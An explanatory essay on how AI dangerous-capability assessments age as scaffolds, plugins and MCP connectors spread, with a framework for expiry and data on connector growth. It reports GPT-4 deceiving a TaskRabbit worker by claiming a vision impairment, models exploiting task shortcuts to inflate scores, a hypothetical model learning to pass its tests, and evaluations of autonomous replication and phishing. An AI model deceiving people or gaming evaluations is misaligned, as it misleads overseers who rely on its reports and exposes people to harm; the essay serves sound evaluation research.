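# How AI capability assessments go out of date as new tools and scaffolds appear

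## What an assessment tests, and what surrounds a model

In a dangerous-capability assessment, an AI developer or an outside body tests a model and judges from the results whether it could do serious harm or help someone else do it. These assessments mostly cover large-scale harms, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and an AI system that copies itself and runs beyond anyone's control. Developers usually assess a model before releasing it, and many publish the results in a document called a system card.

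Assessors can only test a model in a particular set-up, with certain software and tools around it. After release, other people build different set-ups around the same model, and in some of these it can do things the assessors had no chance to observe.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, is an early and well-documented case. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 and described its risks publicly in the *GPT-4 System Card*. On 23 March, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that its chatbot would be able to browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the company Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to GitHub. His program ran GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue whatever goal the user typed in. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that many other developers had made their own versions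 by mid-April. Richards could not alter GPT-4, because he accessed it over the internet as an OpenAI customer.

### How text becomes action

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay the same once the developer has released that version. A computer uses them to work out which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next in a text, adds one to the text, and repeats the calculation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a model pre-trained to predict the next token and then adjusted with human feedback. GPT-4 accepts images as well as text but produces only text. It can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and it does not learn from experience.

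A model by itself can write a command but cannot run it. OpenAI wrote when announcing plugins that a model's text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to follow them.

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. A tool is anything outside the model that it can call, such as a search engine, a command line or a laboratory robot. According to an introduction by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, the word "scaffolding" typically excludes fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and other methods that change the model's internals.

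The same introduction gives a harmless example, a question about what to pack for a trip. Suppose the trip is a weekend in Lisbon. The scaffold adds text to the user's question that describes the one available tool, a weather service that needs a place and a date, and the format for a request. The model then writes a request in that format, naming the weather service, Lisbon and Saturday. This request is only text until the scaffold detects it and sends the query to the weather service. The scaffold adds the forecast, say 14 degrees and rain, to the end of the text so far and runs the model again on all of it. This time the model recommends a raincoat. The scaffold finds no further request in the output, so it shows the answer to the user.

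The weights do not change during the loop. Anything the system "remembers" is text that the scaffold has kept and fed back in. With a command line in place of the weather service and two hundred rounds instead of two, the model can use the same loop to write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. People in the field call a model in such a loop an agent.

The loop also means a model can respond to errors. One tester gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools and a prompt with slots for a thought, an action, the action's input and the resulting observation. At one point the model entered a compound's ordinary name into a tool that accepted only a special notation, and the tool returned an error. The model then called a different tool to look up the notation. A chatbot with no tools would have received neither the error nor a result.

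### The steps of an assessment

Assessors start with a threat scenario, an account of who might do what harm and how the model would contribute. In one scenario for GPT-4, the model gathers money and computing power, copies itself and avoids being shut down. In another, people without formal scientific training who want an unconventional weapon use the model to get information they would otherwise struggle to find.

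Nobody can run such a scenario for real, so evaluators choose tasks that stand in for parts of it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers a successor to GPT-4, has clear examples. In one task, the model got access to a cloud computing account and had to load an open-source language model there and make it available to other programs. Other tasks were easier versions that gave hints or covered only one part of the problem. GPT-4o scored 0% on the full tasks over 100 trials, although it completed some substeps. The easier versions help distinguish a model that is nowhere near success from one that fails at the last stage.

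The assessors then choose a configuration, which is everything they test: model version, settings, tools, scaffold, safeguards and budget. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity of the system (its name and version, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant) from its "operational context", which covers the route of access, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is), auxiliary tools such as plugins, limits on tokens or queries, and the hardware. Two teams testing the same model can differ on every part of this operational context.

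Elicitation is the work of drawing out the strongest performance a model can give. It matters because a low score may mean that the model lacks the capability, or that the set-up failed to bring it out. Safeguards are a common cause of such failures, since a model may refuse a task it is able to do. For this reason, the GPT-4 system card often discusses an early version of the model with minimal safety measures instead of the released one. The scaffold can also hide a capability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a scaffold which tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler one. Such gains vary a great deal and have to be measured. OpenAI therefore recommends that capability claims be based on the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user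 would reasonably have. It asks outside evaluators of its own models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound.

An assessment's score is often a success rate, which depends on how many attempts count. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o passed 95% of the company's research coding interview when one success in a hundred tries was enough, and 19% of SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, when only a single try counted. These are different tests, so the gap between the scores does not measure the value of extra tries, but each score is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries were allowed. Scores can also be too high. METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after its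 staff read the records of the runs and found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks.

Assessors next compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. This comparison is often loose. The 2023 tests of GPT-4's autonomy had no numerical threshold, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reported that its evaluations had found no significant increase in risk compared with existing models. That finding is useful, but it depends on how well assessors understood the older models.

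The last step is to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards (training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring accounts). The decision applies to the model in whatever configurations customers choose, but the evidence for it comes from the few that the assessors tried.

The developer's own staff do much of this work and normally make the decision, but they also bring in outsiders. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts for GPT-4, in fields from chemistry to law, and spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launch. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research now test models from the large developers, as does the British government's AI Security Institute. How much outsiders can learn depends heavily on their access.

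### What the testers of GPT-4 had in front of them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the autonomy tests. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple read-execute-print loop, a program that takes a command, runs it and returns the result, so that the model could execute code, reason in writing before it acted, and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether such a program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and getting people on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to do things the model could not. In one run, a TaskRabbit worker asked the model whether it was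 a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved a visual puzzle for it.

The model was ineffective at the replication task as a whole. OpenAI acknowledged that this finding was limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model and had no access to the final version, which had a longer context window and in some cases solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment of the launch model would require ARC to test that model and do its own fine-tuning.

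A separate test came closer to the way people would soon use GPT-4. The tester with the chemistry tools had given the model a literature search, a molecule lookup service, a web search, a check on whether a compound was for sale, and a planner that proposed modifications to a compound. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model and tools together found alternative compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at a home address, although the supplier had first insisted on a university or laboratory address. OpenAI noted that the same tools could be used to find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The system card also reports that the model on its own often gave vague or mistaken answers about weapons, and that testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Those findings may well be right, but they come from questions put to the model alone, and the chemistry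 test shows how much a few tools can add in the same field.

The cybersecurity findings also depend on the set-up. Security experts hired by OpenAI reported that the model could explain certain weaknesses in a program if the code fit in its context window, but that it was poor at building working attacks. The context window limit is partly due to the scaffold, since software that feeds in a large program piece by piece can get around some of it.

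AutoGPT was a smaller advance on ARC's loop than the excitement that spring suggested. Both ran code and fed the model its own output. AutoGPT used LangChain, an open-source tool for linking prompts together. It added Pinecone, a database that served as a longer memory, and could act on the internet. Its continuous mode let it proceed without the user's input (DirectIndustry, 2023). Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had led the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that such agents were potentially much more powerful than the language models inside them and that it was easy to imagine situations where they would be hard to control.

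AutoGPT was often disappointing in use. It got stuck in loops, invented facts and ran up large bills. ARC's conclusion that GPT-4 could not sustain itself "in the wild" seems to have held up after AutoGPT appeared. But when Richards uploaded his code, the published tests covered neither the version of GPT-4 that it called nor the scaffold he had put around it. OpenAI had predicted in its system card that applications built on GPT-4 would often solve more complex tasks than the model alone, and had argued for testing powerful systems in context.

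### Who does the adding

It makes a difference who builds an addition, because that settles who can examine it beforehand and who can withdraw it.

A model's developer is in the best position to assess it with new tools. OpenAI itself built the web browser and code interpreter in its plugin launch. It limited the browser to retrieving pages, so it could not submit forms, and cut the interpreter off from the internet. Before the wider release, it also had people attack the plugin system, and they found ways for unprotected plugins to send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI could assess this new configuration, nine days after the model came out, because it controlled both the model and the tools.

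Other companies, among them Expedia, Instacart, Wolfram and Zapier, supplied most of the early plugins. OpenAI still controlled access, since it invited plugin developers from a waiting list and its users reached the plugins through ChatGPT. That control matters less now that shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), published by Anthropic in 2024, let any model call any conforming tool.

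Individual users are the hardest to anticipate. Besides AutoGPT, Kahn described BabyAGI. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who did not consider himself a software developer, built it after noticing that people were asking ChatGPT to help them start businesses. His first version planned tasks but did not carry them out. Other developers, including a team from LangChain, soon produced versions that acted on the internet. Developers can upload code to GitHub without review by the company whose model it calls, and several people can build on one person's experimental scaffold within a fortnight.

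OpenAI kept some control over all of these projects because each had to send its requests to OpenAI's servers, where the company could investigate unusual traffic and suspend or ban accounts. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, suggested to Kahn that agents might in future run on free, open-source models as capable as GPT-4. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model and its scaffold on their own machines, and the developer receives no traffic to monitor.

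## What it means for a result to go out of date

An assessment result goes out of date only when somebody builds a new tool or scaffold that lets the model do something it couldn't do before. When a released model does something its assessors never saw, this may be the reason, but the assessors may instead have missed an ability that was already within reach. The definition has to separate these cases because they look alike to an outside observer.

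### Shortfall, growth and expiry

Take one fixed model, meaning one set of weights. Take also an actor with a stated budget of money, time and skill, and a stated kind of access (an ordinary customer account, say, or a copy of the weights). C(t) is the best performance this actor can get from the model with the tools and scaffolds available at time t. The test day is t = 0, and a is the score the assessors reported. The gap between what the actor can get and what the assessors recorded splits into two parts:

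C(t) − a = [C(0) − a] + [C(t) − C(0)]

The shortfall, C(0) − a, is the gap between what the model could do on the test day and what the assessment measured. It comes from weak prompts, too few attempts, refusals, or tools that nobody connected. Ageing is the growth in capability after the test day, C(t) − C(0). The expiry time is the first t at which C(t) reaches the capability threshold.

As an invented example, suppose assessors report that a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer's threshold is 50%. With a better scaffold that was already available, the model would have completed 30%. New tools raise this to 42% over the next eight months, and another tool raises it to 51% in the ninth. The result's expiry time is nine months. Of the 31-point gap between the reported score and the final one, 10 points are shortfall in the original test and 21 are later growth.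 If the model would have completed 50% with the better scaffold on the test day, the expiry time would have been zero, and the testing would have been at fault.

Assessors know only a, the score they measure, because C(0) and C(t) are maxima over everything the actor might try, and no test can try everything. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a careful procedure for measuring how long a task a model can handle. Staff try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold (sometimes a commercial one such as Claude Code or Codex), and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, up to a limit on tokens and time. This gives a score for one well-chosen scaffold at one limit. The score is usually a lower bound on C(0), but it can also be too high, as METR's first figure for GPT-5.4 was.

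A later test doesn't measure growth directly either. If a new team scores 45% where the old team scored 20%, the new team may be better at elicitation. To isolate growth, the new team would have to run both the current set-up and the best one anyone could have assembled on the original test day, using the same tasks and the same version of the model.

### When the best performance falls

C(t) tends to rise because old tools mostly stay available when new ones appear. But it can fall if a company shuts down the service behind a tool, raises its price beyond the actor's budget, or closes the actor's account, or if a developer withdraws the model. When METR (2026) changed its test tasks, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

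Withdrawing a model takes C(t) to zero for a customer, but it makes no difference to someone who has stolen a copy of the weights, and a developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw them at all. The definition therefore has to state the actor's access. A later fall in C(t) also doesn't cancel an expiry. If C(t) reached the threshold in March and the developer withdrew the model in June, the actor had three months in which to use it.

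Withdrawing a model can also leave outsiders with a result they cannot check. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years and, in most cases, automatic logs for at least six months. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that neither provision requires the exact model version to stay callable. An investigator might therefore have complete records of an old test but no way to repeat it.

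### Changes that look like ageing

**The provider changes the model.** Customers usually reach a model through an endpoint, an address their software sends requests to. TAIRC's newsletter essay *Version Drift* notes that Google's "latest" names move to each new release, while OpenAI offers dated snapshots that developers can keep using. It also describes how Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found substantial differences in mathematics, coding and answers to sensitive questions. They couldn't tell from the outputs whether new weights, new safety policies or something else had caused the differences.

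If the weights change, there is a new model to assess and the old C(t) no longer applies. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) recommends that a compliance claim name the endpoint and the test date, since the provider can replace the model without notice. A result can stop matching the model even before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that a developer may change a model significantly in that time. ARC's result for GPT-4 had this mismatch from the start.

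TAIRC also describes changes to the system prompt, filters, search index or tool permissions around unchanged weights. These changes count as ageing if they let the actor get more out of the model. A provider knows when it has made such a change, but not when a stranger uploads a scaffold.

**The model learns while people use it.** Developers today train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this with continual learning, in which the weights keep updating from live use. Its hypothetical example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when assessors test it. Over six months, the assistant learns more about exploiting software from conversations with security researchers. It also learns to refuse less, because users who object to a refusal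 mostly turn out to have honest reasons. Nobody has attacked it or given it a new tool. Testing it constantly might not help, because it could learn from the tests how to pass them.

A system that keeps updating its weights has no single C(t), because it is a series of slightly different models, each with its own. If a model's scaffold instead keeps notes between conversations, the weights stay the same, and any extra performance from the notes counts as growth in C(t). Someone can delete a harmful note, but there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from weights. According to the essay, as of January 2026 continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still fairly far off.

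A result can go out of date when the evaluator changes its test tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task (timed by how long a skilled person takes) at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon was 289 minutes on METR's old set of tasks and 320 minutes on the new set, introduced in January 2026, with the same model weights.

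METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. When METR ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks in both systems, its estimate was 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect. The new software therefore doesn't explain the rise in Opus 4.5's estimate, and the new tasks probably account for most of it, with some random noise. The rise is far smaller than the uncertainty, as METR's 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old tasks and from 170 to 729 on the new ones. Estimates for some other models changed much more, with GPT-5's rising 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 falling 57%.

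METR soon revised the 320-minute estimate too. In March 2026, it corrected a statistical mistake, a penalty term that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Someone comparing the published figures for Opus 4.5 over these months could have reported a gain and then a loss for the same model.

To measure ageing, a later team has to score C(t) and a on the same tasks by the same method. The tasks also have to be hard enough to show improvement. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set, so a model near that limit could improve a good deal with new tools without the figures clearly showing it.

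### Hard cases

If the assessors never connected a search tool that anyone could have connected on the test day, whatever the tool adds belongs to the shortfall, even if nobody connects it until a year later. But "available" has to exclude scaffolds that nobody had yet thought of. A scaffold is only text, so in principle somebody could have typed any scaffold on the test day, and if C(0) included them all, no later scaffold would count as growth.

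C(0) covers what the actor could have obtained, or built with the methods then known, within the stated budget of money, time and skill. AutoGPT is a borderline case because ARC had already built a similar loop. Most of what AutoGPT added was shortfall for an actor with several weeks of a good programmer's time, but growth for someone who could only download and run other people's software. The classification matters because better elicitation can reduce a shortfall before release, but no amount of effort on the test day can show what a future tool will do.

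A tool may also make attempts cheaper without making the model better at the task. Suppose each attempt costs $100 and succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. A budget of $1,000 buys ten attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, about 10%. If a tool cuts the cost per attempt to $10, the same budget buys a hundred attempts and the chance rises to about 63%. C(t) has grown a great deal for this actor, but it has hardly changed for an actor with $100,000, who could already buy a thousand attempts and was almost certain to succeed. C(t) therefore has a definite value only for a stated budget.

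The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that failures have no further consequences, and that the actor can recognise a success. These assumptions are often wrong. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Cheaper attempts help mainly with the tasks that had mixed results.

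C(t) is harder to interpret when the tools include a newer model. Somebody can wrap an old, weak model in a scaffold that passes every request to a much stronger one and returns the answer. Taken literally, C(t) for the old model then jumps to the stronger model's level, and every old assessment goes out of date as soon as any model crosses the threshold. This literal reading isn't useful to anyone who wants to know about the old model.

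The sensible fix is to measure what the old model contributes. Let B(t) be the best performance the same actor can get with the same tools but without the old model. If C(t) equals B(t), the old model adds nothing, and the newer model is the one that needs assessing. The old result has expired only if C(t) reaches the threshold and exceeds B(t). This could happen if the newer model refuses a harmful request but answers innocent-looking parts of it, while the old model, with its safeguards removed, splits up the request and assembles the answers. The same comparison works for any tool that could do the harmful job by itself.

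Finally, a model may write its own scaffold. Its weights stay fixed, so this isn't continual learning. If the model could have written the scaffold on the test day within the actor's budget, the benefit belongs to C(0), and assessors who didn't let the model improve its own set-up left a shortfall. But if a company spends months and a large sum running the model to develop the scaffold, and then publishes the code, an actor who couldn't have afforded that work can download the result. For that actor, C(t) grows on the day of publication.

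### Half-lives and expiry dates

Several authors have proposed giving an evaluation a "half-life" or an expiry date, by which they mean quite different things.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, come closest to the physicist's sense. They consider an organisation's confidence that a decision, such as deploying a system, still has enough evidence behind it. Without new evidence, confidence falls from its starting value Conf₀ at a rate λ:

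Conf(t) ≈ Conf₀ · e^(−λ(t − t₀))

The decision stands only while confidence exceeds a threshold τ. If confidence starts at Conf₀ and decays exponentially at rate λ, the decision lapses after ln(Conf₀/τ)/λ, which can be much sooner than the half-life of ln 2/λ. With an initial confidence of 95%, a required confidence of 80% and a half-life of twelve months, the decision lapses after about three months.

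The exponential form assumes steady decay, but tools arrive in discrete releases. A result may hold until a particular release and fail the same day. An exponential could still describe a large batch of results if decisive tools appeared at random at a constant average rate, because the share of results that still hold would then halve at regular intervals. But a constant rate implies that a two-year-old result is as likely to survive the next month as a new one, which seems doubtful if each new tool brings C(t) a little closer to the threshold. Srivastava and Sah call the exponential illustrative and say that real decay is often discontinuous.

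TAIRC prefers a half-life to a universal expiry date, though it uses the term loosely, since no quantity halves. An evaluation loses value when an institution can no longer show that the system it uses matches the one it tested. A fixed workflow with a pinned model may keep its result for a long time, while an assistant with live search and a model name that can point to new versions may need frequent tests. This is good advice for a public agency that controls its own software, but it is less useful to a developer assessing what strangers might do with its model, because the strangers choose the configurations.

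The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies the term "half-life" to models that learn during deployment, and treats a test of a frozen model as valid until the next version. That assumption does not account for new tools and scaffolds such as AutoGPT.

Failure-First, a commercial research group, uses "half-life" in yet another sense, for the time a grading method takes to lose half its ability to tell safe models from unsafe ones. It puts the half-life of one keyword-based grader at about four weeks, but it assumed the grader's initial accuracy instead of measuring it, and allows that the half-life could be anywhere from two to twelve weeks. A grader can get worse in this way even if C(t) stays constant.

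An expiry date requires less theory, since someone simply has to choose the date. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes keeping a record for each piece of evidence. The record lists the model, prompts, tools and permissions the evidence depends on, a review date, an optional hard expiry, and the changes that should trigger a new test. If the evidence depends critically on a component, a major change to that component invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a re-test, and a small patch requires a check by a person. No approval may outlast the evidence behind it. Srivastava has worked through the scheme only on an invented customer-service agent, and notes that it doesn't model the combined effect of many small patches. The scheme also assumes that whoever keeps the record hears about every change. That is reasonable for a company running its own agent, but a model developer can't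 list a plugin that someone else hasn't written yet.

Under DO-330, a standard for the tools that engineers use to develop and check aircraft software, a relevant change invalidates the earlier approval unless the applicant shows that the change doesn't matter. AI governance documents by default remain valid indefinitely unless somebody objects. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes reversing that default, so that nobody has to predict how quickly an assessment goes out of date. The comparison with aviation is imperfect, because an aircraft company usually makes the change itself and can study it first.

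Any of these schemes needs a clear statement of what the result covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers asked for a justified period of validity and an account of what observed behaviour would end it. They also couldn't tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or included scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. Until that is clear, nobody can say whether the argument covers a new scaffold or goes out of date because of it.

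### The case against relying on an old result

The argument has five premises:

1. A result holds for the configurations that the assessors tested.
2. New tools keep reaching models after release.
3. Some of these tools raise dangerous capability enough to matter.
4. The safety margins that developers set on the test day do not reliably cover the gain.
5. Re-tests come too late, or change too little in the set-up, to catch it.

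Therefore nobody can rely on a result for a model's whole service life.

Many results may stay true for years, since some models are probably too weak for any tool to bring them near a threshold. The argument is that the original assessment alone doesn't justify relying on a result for that long. It would fail if margins were large enough or if re-testing were prompt and thorough, and either would be enough on its own.

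The premise that a result holds only for the tested configurations seems too strong. Every user's set-up differs slightly from those configurations, so no result would be a guide to real use, even on the first day. Assessors treat a test as a sample from which to estimate what the model can do. If they have elicited its abilities well, most sensible set-ups should give roughly the same result, and the choice of scaffold should matter little.

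There is decent evidence that a result can hold up when the tools or scaffold change. METR ran three models on its new tasks in two evaluation frameworks, Vivaria and Inspect, and got time horizons of 56 and 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 116 and 119 for OpenAI's o3, and 6 and 5 for GPT-4o. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six frontier models, each used directly and through three scaffolds, for bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the scaffolds had limited effects on the pooled results.

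In the same experiments, asking identical questions in multiple-choice instead of open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and the researchers suspected that the format change explained much of the third scaffold's effect. Small changes in set-up can change a score a lot, and it is hard to predict which ones will. METR also found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on its old tasks in Vivaria.

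More importantly, these comparisons tested a model in one general-purpose scaffold and then another, or measured how it tends to answer questions. They did not give it a new way of acting on the world, as the chemistry tools did for GPT-4. Good agreement between Vivaria and Inspect is some reason to expect similar results in a third general-purpose scaffold, but it is much weaker evidence about a model connected to laboratory equipment.

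So the premise should make a weaker claim, that a result extends to an untested configuration only as far as there is reason to think the difference doesn't matter. That is enough for the argument, because nobody can examine the difference a tool makes before the tool exists.

The other premises are empirical. Counting the new tools that work with already released models, without the developer's help, would show whether additions keep arriving. To find out whether these tools raise dangerous capability enough to matter, researchers have to test the same weights on dangerous tasks with and without them, then compare the gain with the distance to the threshold. They can check the premise about margins by comparing the allowances developers made at release with the gains measured later. They can check the premise about re-testing by comparing the dates of re-tests with the dates when important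 tools appeared, and by looking at which tools the re-testers connected.

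## Plugins, tool protocols and computer use

A released model can gain tools in two main ways. Someone can write a connector, which is software that lets the model call a particular service, or give the model control of a screen, mouse and keyboard so that it can operate programs that nobody adapted for it. Neither method changes the model's weights, and neither needs the model developer's help once customers can call the model from their own software.

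### How a connector works

In the packing example, the scaffold's author had to describe the weather service to the model and write the code that queried it. Anyone else who wanted forecasts in their scaffold had to repeat that work. With MCP, the weather company or any volunteer writes one part of it for everyone, and each scaffold's author writes the other part once for all tools.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe the parts as hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the model, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's own computer or on a distant one. Inside the host, a client looks after the connection to one server, so a host that uses five servers runs five clients. With MCP, the Lisbon forecast reaches the model like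 this:

1. The host starts a client and points it at the weather server. Until July 2026, the client and server then exchanged opening messages to settle which version of the protocol and which features they would use.
2. The client sends a request named tools/list. The server returns the name of every tool it offers, a description in ordinary language, and the arguments each tool takes. The weather tool takes a place and a date.
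3. The host adds these descriptions to the text that the model reads, next to the descriptions from any other servers.
4. The user asks what to pack, and the model writes its request for the forecast as before.
5. The client passes the request to the server as a tools/call. The server looks up the forecast and returns it.
6. The host adds the forecast to the text and runs the model again.

The tool descriptions arrive while the program is running, unlike in the hand-built scaffold, and the server that sends them may be only a day old. A capable model can usually work out how to use a tool from a decent description, even if the tool did not exist when the model was trained or assessed. The host's author decides which servers to allow and whether the user has to approve each call, so anyone who writes their own host makes those choices themselves.

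AI Central's *MCP*, a newsletter article, gives the usual arithmetic for why a shared standard helps. Take 10 AI applications and 100 tools. If every pair needs its own integration, developers have to write 10 × 100 = 1,000 of them. With MCP, each application implements the client side once and each tool gets one server, which makes 10 + 100 = 110. In general, M × N pieces of work become M + N. (Strictly, M counts applications and not models, but many applications let the user switch models, so one client can serve several.)

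How quickly an assessment goes out of date depends more on the work needed to add the next tool than on the total integration work. Without a standard, tool number 101 needs ten integrations, and ten teams each have to decide that it is worth the trouble. With MCP, one person writes one server, and all ten applications can call it the same day. Each new server therefore adds to the ways people can set up models that are already on the market. The number of tool combinations grows even faster. A hundred tools make 4,950 pairs, so testing ten models with every pair would take 49,500 set-ups. Most pairs are of no interest, but the result in the GPT-4 chemistry test came from using several ordinary tools together.

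### Plugins, directories and skills

The plugins that OpenAI launched for ChatGPT in 2023 were an earlier kind of connector that worked only with that chatbot. Today, users usually pick an app or connector from a directory inside the product. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory, which lists only servers that developers submit. A month later, the official public registry, which lists servers for any application, held about 25 times as many. Some connectors appear in neither place. For example, Anthropic is previewing "tunnels" that link Claude to servers inside a company's private network, which outsiders cannot count.

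A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of job, including which tools to use and how. According to the Japanese technology publisher ITmedia, David Soria Parra of Anthropic, one of MCP's creators, said in a talk that he wants servers to deliver skills as well as tools, so that a company could keep its skills in one registry and distribute them to its agents. A skill for filing expense claims gives the model no new access, so it is closer to a scaffold than to a tool. But a model can have all the right tools and still fail because it uses them badly, and a good skill may fix that.

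### The July 2026 specification

The fifth version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. Many servers used to keep a record of each client between requests, called a session. This was awkward for a popular service running on many machines, because a client's later requests had to return to the same machine, or all the machines had to share the record. The main change in the new version is that each request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The new version also removes the opening exchange, and clients can ask what a server can do but don't have to. Clients can also store the list of tools for a period that the server sets, instead of fetching it every time.

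The release also moved a feature called Tasks out of its experimental stage. With Tasks, the server accepts a long job and the client checks back for the result. Soria Parra described jobs lasting minutes, weeks or months. Features that the maintainers are retiring will keep working for at least twelve months, but developers who relied on sessions have to rewrite some code.

The MCP redesign makes servers cheaper to run for many callers and lets models hand over longer jobs, but it doesn't make a model better at a task. Both changes should bring more connectors. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) links the redesign to a surge in traffic, though the surge began earlier.

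### How fast connectors are growing

People quote several quite different quantities as "MCP growth", and they don't move together.

The number of published servers has risen quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, collected public servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. After discarding entries that were not really servers, it counted 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools by February 2026, up from about 4,888 tools in January 2025. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) counted every entry in the official registry on two dates and found 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. Two counts are not enough to establish a trend, as Afsar says, and the registry may still be adding servers that already existed elsewhere. AI systems now help to write many of the new servers.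 Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026.

Far fewer MCP servers work than marketplaces list. Between July and September 2025, Guo and colleagues collected about 17,000 entries from six MCP marketplaces. They removed placeholders, unmodified copies and projects without working code, leaving 8,401 valid projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients). More than half of the listings were abandoned or of little value. A manual check of 500 entries suggested that the filter was about 93.5% accurate.

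Of the valid servers, 40.9% had been updated within the previous 90 days. The paper also reports that 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year, which can't be literally true because Anthropic had published MCP less than ten months earlier. Perhaps some links led to repositories that held older software. The study's maintenance figures look less reliable than its count of valid projects.

Afsar drew 400 servers at random and tried to start each one once, without repairing anything or supplying a password. 48.8% started, 37.5% failed, and 13.3% needed credentials. Some in that last group would presumably work for a user who had an account, so the share that a determined person could use may be nearer 60%. The sample covers only servers that users install on their own computers from one package library. These servers made up 30.7% of the registry. By August, servers that run only on somebody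 else's machine had become the largest group.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed a set of remote servers for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Servers also change under the same name. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the whole registry in August 2026, found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised between versions, 40.6% had done so silently, and 4.2% had moved their connection to a different host while keeping their registered name. A record that says "tested with server X" may therefore not identify what was tested unless it includes the version and, for a remote server, the date.

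The number of MCP calls is a better guide to what models are doing, but almost every figure for it comes from a company with an interest in MCP. ITmedia reported that Claude handled more than 1.2 billion calls a month through MCP-compatible connectors in the first quarter of 2026, a figure that presumably came from Anthropic. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, and that they more than doubled during August. The rise since January is equivalent to doubling about once a month.

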